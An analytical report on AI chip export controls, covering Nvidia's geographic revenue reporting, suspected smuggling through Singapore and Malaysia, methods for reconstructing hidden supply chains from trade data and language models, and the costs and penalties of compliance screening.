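In early 2025 many people suspected that Nvidia's Singapore revenue really came from Chinese buyers who had moved their orders there. Singapore has few users of AI chips, but Nvidia's revenue there had risen from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Over a slightly longer period, China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from about 22% to 13%.

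The suspicion grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful AI model, in January 2025. US officials reportedly investigated whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. DeepSeek said it had used Nvidia chips that it acquired before the US restricted them. According to TrendForce, members of Congress singled out Singapore in a letter to the National Security Adviser that called for strict licensing for countries unwilling to curb shipments to China. A Singaporean minister responded that the country was a trusted business hub with zero tolerance for wrongdoing.

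Nvidia's answer was that its customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing while our products are almost always shipped elsewhere", in a footnote quoted by the investment blog waterboystocks. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue by invoice address but less than 2% by shipments, NBC Miami reports. An article from The Economist, Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, instead describes the 2% as a share of the chips sold through Singapore. The difference is large:

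- 2% of Nvidia's total revenue: $130.5 billion × 0.02 ≈ $2.6 billion
- 2% of its Singapore revenue: $23.7 billion × 0.02 ≈ $0.5 billion

The first calculation matches Nvidia's disclosure, so shipments to Singapore could have been worth up to $2.6 billion. That is a small share of Nvidia's revenue but more than enough for a large smuggling operation.

Nvidia's answer still explains the 18% well. Its later figures support that answer, showing that more than 80% of the Singapore invoices went to companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. In August 2025, when Singapore's share had reached 22%, Nvidia told investors that the invoices were mainly for US customers, according to *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of its earnings call. Wccftech adds that some of the revenue came from makers of gaming cards with operations in the region.

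The tenfold increase is also less striking because Nvidia's total revenue grew almost fivefold over the same two years. If Singapore had kept its 8.5% share from fiscal 2023, the revenue attributed to it would still have risen to $11.1 billion. A few large customers moving their invoicing to Singapore could account for the remaining $12.6 billion.

Smuggling could explain only part of Nvidia's Singapore revenue. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. At $30,000 each, those chips would account for $4.2 billion, or 18%, of that revenue if smugglers had bought all of them through Singapore invoices. Epoch AI's estimates allow for a higher number of smuggled chips.

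None of this rules out smuggling through Singapore. "Shipped elsewhere" could mean Texas or Malaysia, and Nvidia's footnote does not give the destinations. In February 2025 Singapore police arrested three men over servers worth $390 million, which prosecutors say went to Singaporean companies and then to Malaysia.

That case had little to do with Nvidia's figures, though it seemed to confirm the suspicion about them. Server makers such as Dell sold those machines, and Nvidia would have recorded its chips under the server makers' invoice addresses, which were not necessarily in Singapore. Chips may have been smuggled through Singapore, but the 18% was poor evidence of it.

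### Checking against customs records

Customs records track the physical goods more closely. Beven reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024. Shipments in March alone were worth nearly $2 billion, more than three times February's total.

A lawful explanation is possible, because the Malaysian state of Johor was building data centres very quickly. Its capacity, including sites still under construction or planned, had grown from 10 megawatts in early 2021 to more than 1,500 by 2024. A rough calculation shows how much of that the imports would need:

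- Number of processors at $30,000 each: $3.6 billion ÷ $30,000 = 120,000
- Number of servers with eight processors each: 120,000 ÷ 8 = 15,000
- Power at 10 kilowatts per server: 15,000 × 10 kilowatts = 150 megawatts

Johor's data centres could easily have housed the chips if a good part of the state's planned capacity was already running. If only 50 megawatts were free, most of the chips would have had to go into storage or to another country. An investigator would therefore want to know how much capacity was ready in March 2025. Chinese companies such as ByteDance also rented data-centre space in Johor, so even chips that stayed in Malaysia could have served Chinese users.

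US customs records would not help much with this check, because many Nvidia chips never enter the US. Epoch AI found that US trade statistics record no export of goods when Nvidia sells such a chip to a foreign buyer. An analyst has to use records from Taiwan and the countries that import from it, and most of these records show only the first destination unless someone declares a later shipment.

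### Investors and the securities regulator

Some investors believe Nvidia changed its method to avoid questions. In *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, kakashiii111 (2025) had already accused Nvidia and its auditor, PwC, of inventing their own definition of geographic revenue. The accusation is weak on accounting grounds, because the standard lets each company choose a reasonable method and disclose it.

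The new method made Nvidia look more dependent on China, raising the Chinese figure for fiscal 2025 by 46%. But it removed the row for Singapore, which had attracted the most suspicion, just after its share had reached 22%. Nvidia could have answered its critics better by publishing both sets of figures and adding shipping destinations.

US securities regulators are investigating Nvidia's accounting. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. It is unclear whether the inquiry concerns the change of method. Members of Congress and US states are separately asking whether Nvidia evaded export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). An accounting table could be accurate even if Nvidia did evade those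 rules.

Investors have also tried to estimate Nvidia's China exposure themselves. Culper Research, a short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, challenged Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia was "100% out" of China. According to *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, it used look-through estimates, which count sales that reach a country through intermediaries.

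Huang's October 2025 statement does not necessarily conflict with the 9.1% in Nvidia's accounts, because the accounts cover all products and a full year, including the months before the H20 ban. Culper's estimates concern a different question, and Culper stands to gain if investors believe them.

### Where the figures are useful

Sales by country are most reliable for comparing a company with itself over time, as long as the company counts them the same way. An investor can therefore use the fall in China's share of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2026 to estimate how much revenue another ban would put at risk, though the estimate would leave out revenue from chips that reach China through other countries.

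The figures can also help an agency with few staff decide where to look first. In 2025 BIS had a single export-control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, according to Erich Grunewald, whom Beven quotes. A sudden jump in shipments to a place without enough power to run the hardware would be a good reason for that officer to visit, and a much stronger one than a jump in invoices.

A seller can learn more from its own orders than outsiders can from its annual totals. For Orchid Cloud, it could put all five locations in one record. The seller would need to stop and check the licence requirement because the parent is in Shenzhen, and ask the integrator for proof of delivery because of the difference between Penang and Bangkok. The Dublin invoice would need little more than a note, because large companies often handle their bills in one place.

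To find out whether the servers are really near Bangkok, the seller needs evidence from the site or from the chips. Comparing addresses is not enough, because most mismatches come from ordinary customers and a smuggler could make the addresses match by renting an office in the right city.

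## Can hidden tiers be reconstructed from trade and company data?

A company whose distributors and suppliers won't name their own partners can look for them in the trade or ownership records that customs offices, company registries and stock exchanges keep. Researchers combine these records to work out who deals with whom. Nobody designed the records for this purpose, and each kind has gaps.

| Source | What it can show | Main gaps |
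|---|---|---|
| Customs records | The sender, the recipient, the value and a description of the goods | Many countries keep company names secret, and the trader writes the description |
| Company registries | Directors and shareholders | Some places publish little about owners, and one person can hold shares for another |
| Public procurement notices | What a public body bought, and from which supplier | Private buyers publish nothing, and the supplier need not say where it got the goods |
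| Securities filings | Some large customers and suppliers of listed companies | Unlisted companies usually file nothing, and listed ones leave out small partners |
| Commercial supply-chain databases | Links that analysts gather from filings and other company disclosures | Access is expensive, and large listed companies dominate |

Company filings often don't name even important customers and suppliers. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose that a customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Chinese listed companies typically report only their top five suppliers and customers, according to *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026).

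Commercial databases inherit these gaps. One of the largest, S&P Capital IQ, has about 930,000 supply links for 580,000 companies, or fewer than two per company. Value-added tax records of sales between companies, which exist in Belgium, Hungary and Ecuador, suggest how much is missing. Research on such records, cited in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026), found an average of 30 to 50 links per company. About 55% of the links changed from one year to the next. But these records are hard to get, and they don't cover links across borders.

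### Look-through exposure

A firm's face-value exposure to a country includes only what it buys there directly. Its look-through exposure also includes what its suppliers buy there, what their suppliers buy there, and so on.

Suppose a server maker buys nothing from China but gets 40% of its inputs from a module maker that buys 30% of its own inputs there. The server maker's look-through exposure is 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%. A longer route adds to the total:

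| Route from China to the server maker | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchases | 0 | 0% |
| Through the module maker | 0.40 × 0.30 | 12% |
| Through a board maker that provides 20% of the module maker's inputs and buys half of its own in China | 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 4% |
| All routes | 12% + 4% | 16% |

A real economy has too many routes to list, and some form loops, as when a chipmaker buys servers that contain its own chips. Economists add up all the routes at once with a method that the economist Wassily Leontief introduced in the 1930s. They start with a table, A, in which each column is a buyer and each row a supplier. Each entry is the value of the supplier's goods that the buyer needs to produce one dollar of output. The full set of direct and indirect requirements is then:

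L = (I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A contains the direct purchases, A² the routes with one company in between, and A³ the routes with two. Inverting I − A gives the sum of the infinite series I + A + A² + A³ + … in one step.

The formula measures inputs as a share of output, whereas the example used shares of purchases. These differ because part of a module's price covers wages and profit. If purchased inputs made up only half the price, the first route would account for 6% of the server maker's spending, not 12%.

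A similar calculation works downstream. If a chip company sells nothing directly to China but makes 40% of its sales to a distributor that resells 30% of those goods there, 12% of the company's sales are exposed to China.

*Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) applied the formula to 17 US manufacturing sectors, using Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tables that cover 65 economies. In 2018 the US electronics sector got about 1.6% of its manufactured inputs from China at face value and 4.4% on a look-through basis. In eight of the 17 sectors, the look-through figure was more than four times the face-value one. China had become the largest foreign supplier to over 90% of US manufacturing sectors, according to Brookings' summary of the paper, *Hidden exposure* (2023).

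The hidden part was large compared with direct purchases but small compared with total industrial inputs, more than 80% of which American manufacturers bought at home. The figures predate the chip controls by four years. They also do not show how easily a manufacturer could switch suppliers, which Baldwin and colleagues list as a major limitation.

A more basic problem for a compliance officer is that such figures describe sectors, not individual companies. Suppose an industry has ten server makers of equal size, nine with no exposure to China and one with 40%. The industry average is 4%, which is wrong for all ten. The OECD tables also put AI servers in the same sector as optical instruments. To learn about one company, an investigator needs data on links between named firms.

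### How programs predict missing links

A researcher who knows part of a supply network can train a program to predict the rest. The usual method, link prediction, hides some of the known links and trains the program on the others. The program then scores pairs of companies on how likely one is to supply the other. If the hidden links get high scores, the researcher applies the program to pairs with no known link. *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* (2025) classifies each pair as linked or not and keeps the high-scoring pairs as probable links.

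Early programs predicted unknown supply links from the pattern of known ones. For example, if two toolmakers share five suppliers, a company that supplies one of them is a good candidate to supply the other. Later programs use graph neural networks, which describe each company with a list of numbers and repeatedly mix in the numbers of its neighbours. After two rounds, a company's description reflects firms two links away. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Electronics Supply Chain Knowledge Graphs* (Elhambakhsh, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces this development and notes a more recent approach that adds logical rules.

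Language models can make similar predictions. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025) includes a test in which a model uses descriptions of two companies, along with their known suppliers and customers, to predict whether the first supplies the second.

A language model can also look for links stated in a filing, news story or web page. This is more useful for compliance because it gives a person evidence to check, such as a web page naming a customer. A prediction score of 0.8 is only a reason to look for such evidence. Köse and colleagues argue that prediction may recover the overall shape of a network but can't reliably measure how much one firm depends on another.

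### What recent studies found

Köse and colleagues tried the second approach on the chip industry. They started with 21,245 companies from Orbis, a commercial company database, and collected 170 million archived web pages from 2015 to 2025. After filtering these, they used the language model GPT-4o-mini to read about 200,000 pages and classify any relationship it found as supply, partnership or ownership. This cost about $130 and produced a network of just over 1,300 companies.

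In a test on 100 hand-labelled pages, 88% of the relationships the model reported were correct (its precision), and it found 70% of the relationships that human readers found (its recall). An earlier system that read companies' annual reports to US regulators had a precision of about 83% but a recall below 20%.

The 70% applies only to relationships that someone mentioned on a page. A reseller that never names its supplier online does not count as a miss. A comparison with S&P Capital IQ gives a better idea of how much both sources leave out. Among the 493 companies that appear in both:

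- the web pages gave 1,692 supply links
- S&P listed 3,031
- only 380 links were in both

S&P therefore already had 22% of the links from the web, and the web pages revealed only 13% of S&P's. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. They tag and release one catch of fish, then count the tagged fish in the next catch. The same calculation here gives an estimated total of 3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380, or about 13,500 links. The two sources together have 4,343 of these, roughly a third.

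That total is rough. It is too high if many of the listed links are mistakes, and too low if both sources over-represent relationships that companies like to publicise. The undercount is probably the larger error, since a small supplier gains more from advertising that it sells to Intel than from naming an obscure reseller.

Fukada and Mizuno searched the web for information on 130,685 Chinese companies. To save money, they gave their language model only the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. For listed companies, this method found 9.3 times as many relationships as a standard database of Chinese filings. In a trial with 100 companies, using the full pages found almost 20 times as many relationships as the extracts did, but the model had to process 251 times as much text.

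The researchers graded each link by source type, such as a government site or a news outlet, but they caution that the grade doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the additional links could therefore be false, and some are partnerships that may involve no sale.

Small suppliers are harder to find. In *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling*, Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026) built a program that searches the web for makers of chipmaking equipment, identifies gaps in its coverage, and searches those next. Its precision was 16.5%, the best of the methods they compared, and its combined score for precision and recall implies a recall of about 10%. The program used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably read the same pages more accurately, but it could not find a supplier that no page mentions.

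### Why a good test score may not carry over

Researchers often test link prediction on equal numbers of real and false links. Real networks are mostly empty, so the same program can do much worse outside the test. Suppose it recognises 90% of real links and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones:

| | Balanced test | Network of 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Real links | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Pairs with no link | 5,000 | 994,000 |
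| Real links it reports | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| False links it reports | 250 | 49,700 |
| Share of reported links that are real | 95% | 8% |

An investigator could raise the 8% by keeping only the highest scores, but would then miss more of the real links.

A program can also score well on a test because most of the answers are easy to predict. Elhambakhsh and colleagues used 632 million searches for electronic parts to try to forecast which parts distributors would have in stock. Repeating the last observation was right more than 90% of the time. They also used a sample chosen to include more of the changes that this rule missed. Their model scored 0.61 on those changes, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Smuggling resembles the changes more than the routine cases, because a trader has to depart from an established pattern to divert goods.

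The most serious problem is that researchers test these programs by hiding links that companies had disclosed. A program may become very good at finding an open company's missing suppliers by their resemblance to its known ones. But a front company registered last month has no known suppliers or customers, so the program has little data to use. The front company's owner can also arrange a few ordinary purchases to make it look like any other reseller.

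Nobody has a complete supplier network to check a reconstruction against. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, calls the lack of data the main obstacle, because firms keep their supplier relationships confidential and no single party sees all of them.

### How C4ADS traced restricted chips

The Washington research group C4ADS used public records more traditionally. For *Covert Compute*, published on 9 September 2026, it looked for documents that mentioned restricted Nvidia chips and identified three pathways by which the chips likely reach Chinese users.

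| Pathway | Records | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes buy chips through Chinese suppliers | Chinese government records, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Traders send chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Trade data, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million |
| Complicated ownership hides who controls a buyer | Corporate records | Megaspeed, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has owners who may have ties to China |

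The totals measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added. The first counts chips already in China, and the second counts goods on the way, which could include some of the same chips. The third is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, including lawful purchases.

The university contracts are the clearest evidence of who the buyers were. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were often a small part of a mixed, multimillion-dollar order, so an official could easily overlook them. C4ADS's July fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives examples. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract, so the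 notice is evidence only of demand.

These documents are weaker evidence of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the A100 since October 2022, but a supplier in 2025 could have been selling one that entered China before the restriction. Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market and could legally sell it there until the rules changed in late 2023. A contract names only the last seller and the buyer, so it omits the earlier tiers where someone may have broken the law.

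Trade records reveal some of the hidden tiers. In 2024, C4ADS worked with The New York Times to review more than 100,000 procurement documents. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. An open-source investigation by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, that went to two Chinese companies through other Asian countries.

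An analyst using this method cannot tell whether the servers that left Vietnam are the ones that arrived from Taiwan unless both customs entries list serial numbers. The search also finds only shipments whose forms say "H100". It misses traders who write "computer parts", so the 50 shipments probably over-represent traders who were careless or saw no reason to hide.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and a comparison with Epoch AI's estimates supports that. If each chip cost $30,000, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together with the 56 university chips, that is less than 0.2% of 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

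National trade totals capture more of the volume but don't identify the parties involved. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because an exporter has more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than an importer has to lie to Chinese customs. Legitimate trade could also explain part of it. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about, so a Malaysian-made server that goes to China through Singapore can create the same mismatch.

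### What the Megaspeed records established

Ownership research led to a much bigger buyer than the shipment records did. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed bought its hardware not from Nvidia but from Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US restrictions. If so, Megaspeed was a second-tier customer of Nvidia, buying through a Chinese-owned company.

C4ADS wrote only that Megaspeed's owners "may have ties" to China. In November, *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reported that corporate records connect the company to past Chinese state investment through a network of other firms. Past investment is a good reason to ask who controls the company now, but the licence rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which past investment does not establish.

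Some of the strongest warning signs came from site visits, which revealed facts that no company registry would have contained. A letter released by Senator Cotton's office describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes.

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List in late November 2026. By then US investigators had been looking at the company for more than a year, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it 17 months earlier. The listing makes the suspicion more credible but is not a finding that Megaspeed broke the law, because BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests.

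The same kind of research can help with buyers that seem more ordinary. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found Chinese ownership behind at least two Californian customers of Nvidia. A seller that checked only their addresses would have had no reason to ask about a foreign parent company.

### Deciding whom to question

To penalise a seller or reseller for diversion, BIS has to show that a particular controlled item went to a forbidden place or user without a required licence. Some charges also require proof of knowledge. Public records seldom identify the individual item, and outsiders usually cannot check for a licence because US law keeps applications confidential. A predicted link between two companies is even weaker evidence, because it concerns their general business rather than a particular shipment.

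Companies and officials can still use these methods to choose whom to question, as long as they expect to spend staff time clearing many false leads. Sellers choose better when they compare outside data with their own sales records. The four American chipmakers found possible diverters to Russia this way after BIS sent them customs data, and they did not need a predictive model.

For example, a server maker might learn from trade data that a Vietnamese customer has been sending servers to Beijing. The maker would not know whether those servers were its own, but it could ask the customer for serial numbers and proof of where the maker's servers are now. If the customer can show that they are running in Hanoi, sales can continue. If the customer refuses to answer, the maker has an unresolved red flag and should hold the next order.

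## What does due diligence cost, and when does more of it stop paying?

Holding an order while waiting for proof of delivery costs the seller money, and it also costs an honest customer money if the servers arrive late. Most checks find nothing wrong. Whether another check is worth making depends on its cost, its chance of finding a diverted order, and the harm that order would do.

### Where the money goes

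A seller of AI hardware has five main kinds of compliance cost:

| Cost | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and lawyers | Reading the rules, classifying products, investigating red flags | Complicated rules and more flagged orders |
| Data subscriptions | Ownership records, restricted lists, trade data | More countries and sources, but only slightly with extra orders |
| Audits and site visits | Travel, outside auditors, follow-up | More sites to visit |
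| Delay | Stock that the seller has paid for but cannot ship | Larger orders and longer waits |
| Lost sales | Honest customers who give up, or whom the seller refuses | More false alarms |

Much of the public evidence on these costs comes from the companies that pay them. GAO analysed 145 public comments on the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and interviewed four chip companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations. Companies reported hiring staff for due diligence, paying lawyers to interpret the rules and building new business systems. Some stopped exporting until they understood what the rules allowed. Others dropped customers they thought might worry BIS. One company with a plant in China struggled to make sure its suppliers knew what they could still ship, and the confusion disrupted its supplies.

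Commenters have an interest in stressing their costs, and GAO did not put dollar figures on those costs. The people it interviewed also disagreed about which problems mattered most. Toolmakers, for example, had more trouble than chip designers with foreign competitors that faced looser rules.

Lawyers who advise exporters describe similar problems. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, took effect on one day's notice and was especially hard on small and medium-sized firms. They also say that licence waits had become the longest in more than 30 years and that exporters lost sales as a result. BIS maintains that it processed licences "expeditiously" in 2025, when it handled about 30,500 applications. Both accounts could be right if BIS approved routine applications quickly while commercially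 sensitive ones waited.

Companies also pay more when they cannot get answers from the government. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis by experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the University of Georgia, finds that BIS is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. The analysis proposes four steps to keep the resulting burden manageable. A large exporter with an unanswered question can pay for a legal opinion, but a small reseller may turn down the order.

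### Half an hour per licence

US agencies must estimate how long the paperwork required by their rules takes. BIS estimates 29.7 minutes for a licence application, three minutes for an electronic export declaration, less than a minute for keeping records, and 15 hours for a company's request to leave the Entity List or change its entry.

By that estimate, licence applications cost the whole country very little:

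- Time per year: 30,500 applications × 29.7 minutes ≈ 15,100 hours
- Cost at $88 an hour, a rate that another federal estimate uses for analysts: about $1.3 million

Eight full-time employees could do that much work. The estimate may be fair for filling in a form, but someone first has to identify the buyer's ultimate parent, contact the data centre and resolve any red flags.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting. Suppose a seller has $10 million worth of servers ready to ship, borrows at 8% a year and waits 90 days for a licence. The interest comes to about $197,000, while the official paperwork cost is $44. The servers may also lose value during those 90 days if Nvidia releases a faster chip.

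### The price of asking suppliers

A different US law has produced a much fuller estimate. Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese chips, starting on 23 December 2027. The ban covers government purchases, not exports, but it makes contractors seek information about suppliers several tiers away.

The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The rule would require contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their products and certify that they contain no prohibited chips. The council estimates that this would cost companies about $1.8 billion over ten years, including $489 million in the first year.

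| Task | Average cost per company | Companies in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $352 | 550,000 |
| Inquiry by a direct contractor | $1,118 | 45,900 |
| Inquiry by a supplier or subcontractor | $380 | 229,500 |
| Replacing a product that it resells or uses | $50,000 | 2,295 |
| Redesigning a product that it makes | $325,000 | 115 |

The inquiries would cost $139 million in the first year, or about $60,000 for each of the 2,295 companies that the council assumes would find a prohibited chip before bidding. The resulting replacements and redesigns would cost slightly more, at $152 million.

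The figure of $380 per supplier looks low. At $88 an hour, it pays for a little over four hours of work. Almost half of the large companies in BIS's survey on older chips could not tell whether they used any from Chinese-owned foundries, and most of them would probably have needed more than half a day to find out.

The number of suppliers is also a guess. The FAR Council has no data on it and assumes five for each contractor. If each of those suppliers had to ask five more, they would make another 1.1 million inquiries, costing $436 million at the same price per inquiry. Contractors share many suppliers, so the true number of inquiries would be smaller, but one extra tier could still cost more than all the inquiries in the official estimate.

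The proposal has two features that could lower the cost of inquiries or encourage companies to be more honest. The Commerce Department may publish a list of companies that have certified their products as free of the prohibited chips. Contractors could rely on that list unless they had reason to doubt an entry, so a supplier could certify once instead of answering each customer separately. The rule would also protect a company from civil liability if it promptly reported a prohibited chip in a product that someone else had made. Export law gives sellers less of this protection, so looking for problems is riskier for them.

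### How many false alarms is one diverted order worth?

Suppose a server maker receives 10,000 orders a year, and 20 of them will be diverted. Its screening flags 80% of those 20 orders and 5% of the rest. An employee investigates each flagged order, which costs $2,000 per order.

- Diverted orders flagged: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Honest orders flagged: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499
- Total cost: 515 × $2,000 = $1.03 million
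- Cost per diverted order found: $1.03 million ÷ 16 ≈ $64,000

Only 3% of the flags are right, because honest orders outnumber diverted ones by about 500 to one.

Now suppose the company screens only the 1,000 riskiest orders, such as large ones from new resellers, and these include 15 of the 20 diverted orders. The same screening finds 12 of those 15 and wrongly flags 49 legitimate orders. The table compares this with screening every order, and with a stricter test that catches 95% of diverted orders but wrongly flags 20% of legitimate ones.

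| Policy | Diverted orders found | Honest orders flagged | Total cost | Cost per diverted order found | Cost of each extra one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the 1,000 riskiest orders | 12 | 49 | $122,000 | $10,000 | – |
| Screen all orders | 16 | 499 | $1.03 million | $64,000 | $227,000 |
| Screen all orders more strictly | 19 | 1,996 | $4.03 million | $212,000 | $1 million |

The last column is the best guide to when to stop. Going from the first policy to the second costs an extra $908,000 and finds four more diverted orders, or $227,000 for each additional order found. That could be a bargain if each order contains $10 million worth of accelerators, but not if each contains one graphics card. A company should therefore spend more on checking its largest orders, since a $20,000 site visit would add almost nothing to the cost of a $170 million sale.

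False alarms can cost more than the inquiries. If the company loses a tenth of the honest orders it flags, and each would have earned $30,000 in profit, screening everything costs it another $1.5 million, compared with about $150,000 under the first policy. Refused customers are harmed too, and a university or start-up may have no other supplier.

The savings depend on knowing which orders are risky. If the 1,000 orders were a random sample, they would contain only two diverted ones on average, and finding each would still cost about $64,000. Smugglers can also learn what sellers look for and split a large order or place it through an established company. A seller that never checks its low-risk orders would miss these orders, so it should check a few low-risk ones at random.

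The example also assumes that every investigation finds the truth. Some will fail because the customer lies or refuses to answer. Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and an expert quoted by Kharon, which sells compliance data, expects this to make Chinese companies less willing to share information. If half the investigations of diverted orders fail, the cost of finding each diverted order doubles.

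Regulators can also target risk, but they usually have to do it less precisely than sellers. The November 2026 licence requirement for five more countries covers both honest and dishonest Malaysian data centres, while a seller can distinguish between two customers in the same city.

### What a seller stands to lose

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and rises with inflation. Criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a server maker far more than a fine.

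Recent penalties vary widely. Applied Materials paid about $252 million, the maximum of twice the value of its sales. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution with the Justice Department and BIS over sales to China (Carlson, 2025, *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*). In January 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million. CM Trade Law's *Export Control Compliance* reports that Exyte's Shanghai affiliate had admitted to causing the illegal transfer of about $2.8 million in goods, so the penalty was 54% of their value.

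The software case gives sellers more reason to worry about questions they did not ask, because BIS relied on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a "high probability". As of December 2024, Senate investigators had found no case like it.

A fine influences a seller only as far as the seller expects to pay it:

Expected fine = chance that the order is diverted × chance that BIS fines the seller if it is × size of the fine

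Suppose a $10 million order would earn a profit of $1 million, and the seller thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer will divert the goods. If the fine would be the maximum of $20 million, refusing the order makes financial sense when BIS would penalise the seller in more than 25% of diversion cases (0.20 × 0.25 × $20 million = $1 million). If the fine would be about $5.4 million, the Exyte rate, that threshold rises to about 93%.

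Neither rate seems likely when a reseller diverts the hardware. Epoch AI assumes in its middle case that only 25% of smuggling becomes public, and prosecutors have often treated the server maker as a victim. Fines alone therefore give a seller little reason to refuse a profitable order that looks slightly suspicious. The risk of prison, an export ban or a damaged reputation adds to that reason but is hard to budget for.

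A fine's effect also depends on the company's size. The maximum fine grows with the value of the sale, but the flat amount of $374,474 means little to a company like Nvidia, which takes in that much in less than a minute. An expert quoted by Kharon said big companies would give small penalties little attention.

Some officials agree that the fines are too low. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes Peters, a BIS official, as saying that they "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He pointed out that the law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation. Newsroom America, citing CSIS, reports that fines have already risen to three times their recent average. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training has slowed at the same time and that pending bills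 could raise fines further.

Higher fines would make sellers more careful but would also lead them to refuse more honest customers. If the fine in the example doubled to $40 million and BIS penalised 25% of diverted sales, the seller would be better off turning away any buyer it thought more than 10% likely to divert. Up to nine in ten of the buyers just above that line would be honest. Catching more guilty sellers would also strengthen deterrence, and better evidence would help BIS avoid punishing careful sellers.

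### What export controls have cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), published by the New York Fed, has the most detailed evidence on lost business. It examines what happened to American companies after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two related lists.

They matched the lists with a commercial database of suppliers and customers. For most of the analysis, they compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison covered the three years before and after a listing. For share prices, they used 250 listings affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, and measured how far each supplier's shares moved beyond what market trends would predict.

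| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price, up to 20 days after the listing | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |
| Chinese customers dropped, not counting listed ones | Up 50% to 75% |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60% to 68% |

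The average supplier lost $857 million in market value when share prices fell. Across 156 suppliers, the loss comes to about $130 billion, the study's headline figure. Banks also lent the suppliers less and charged them more. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

The $130 billion loss in market value is not a compliance cost. Much of it presumably reflects sales that the government meant to stop, which companies would lose even if checking customers were free. Share prices also include investors' guesses about future restrictions. The loss is a one-time change in the value of all future profits, so it cannot be compared directly with annual compliance spending.

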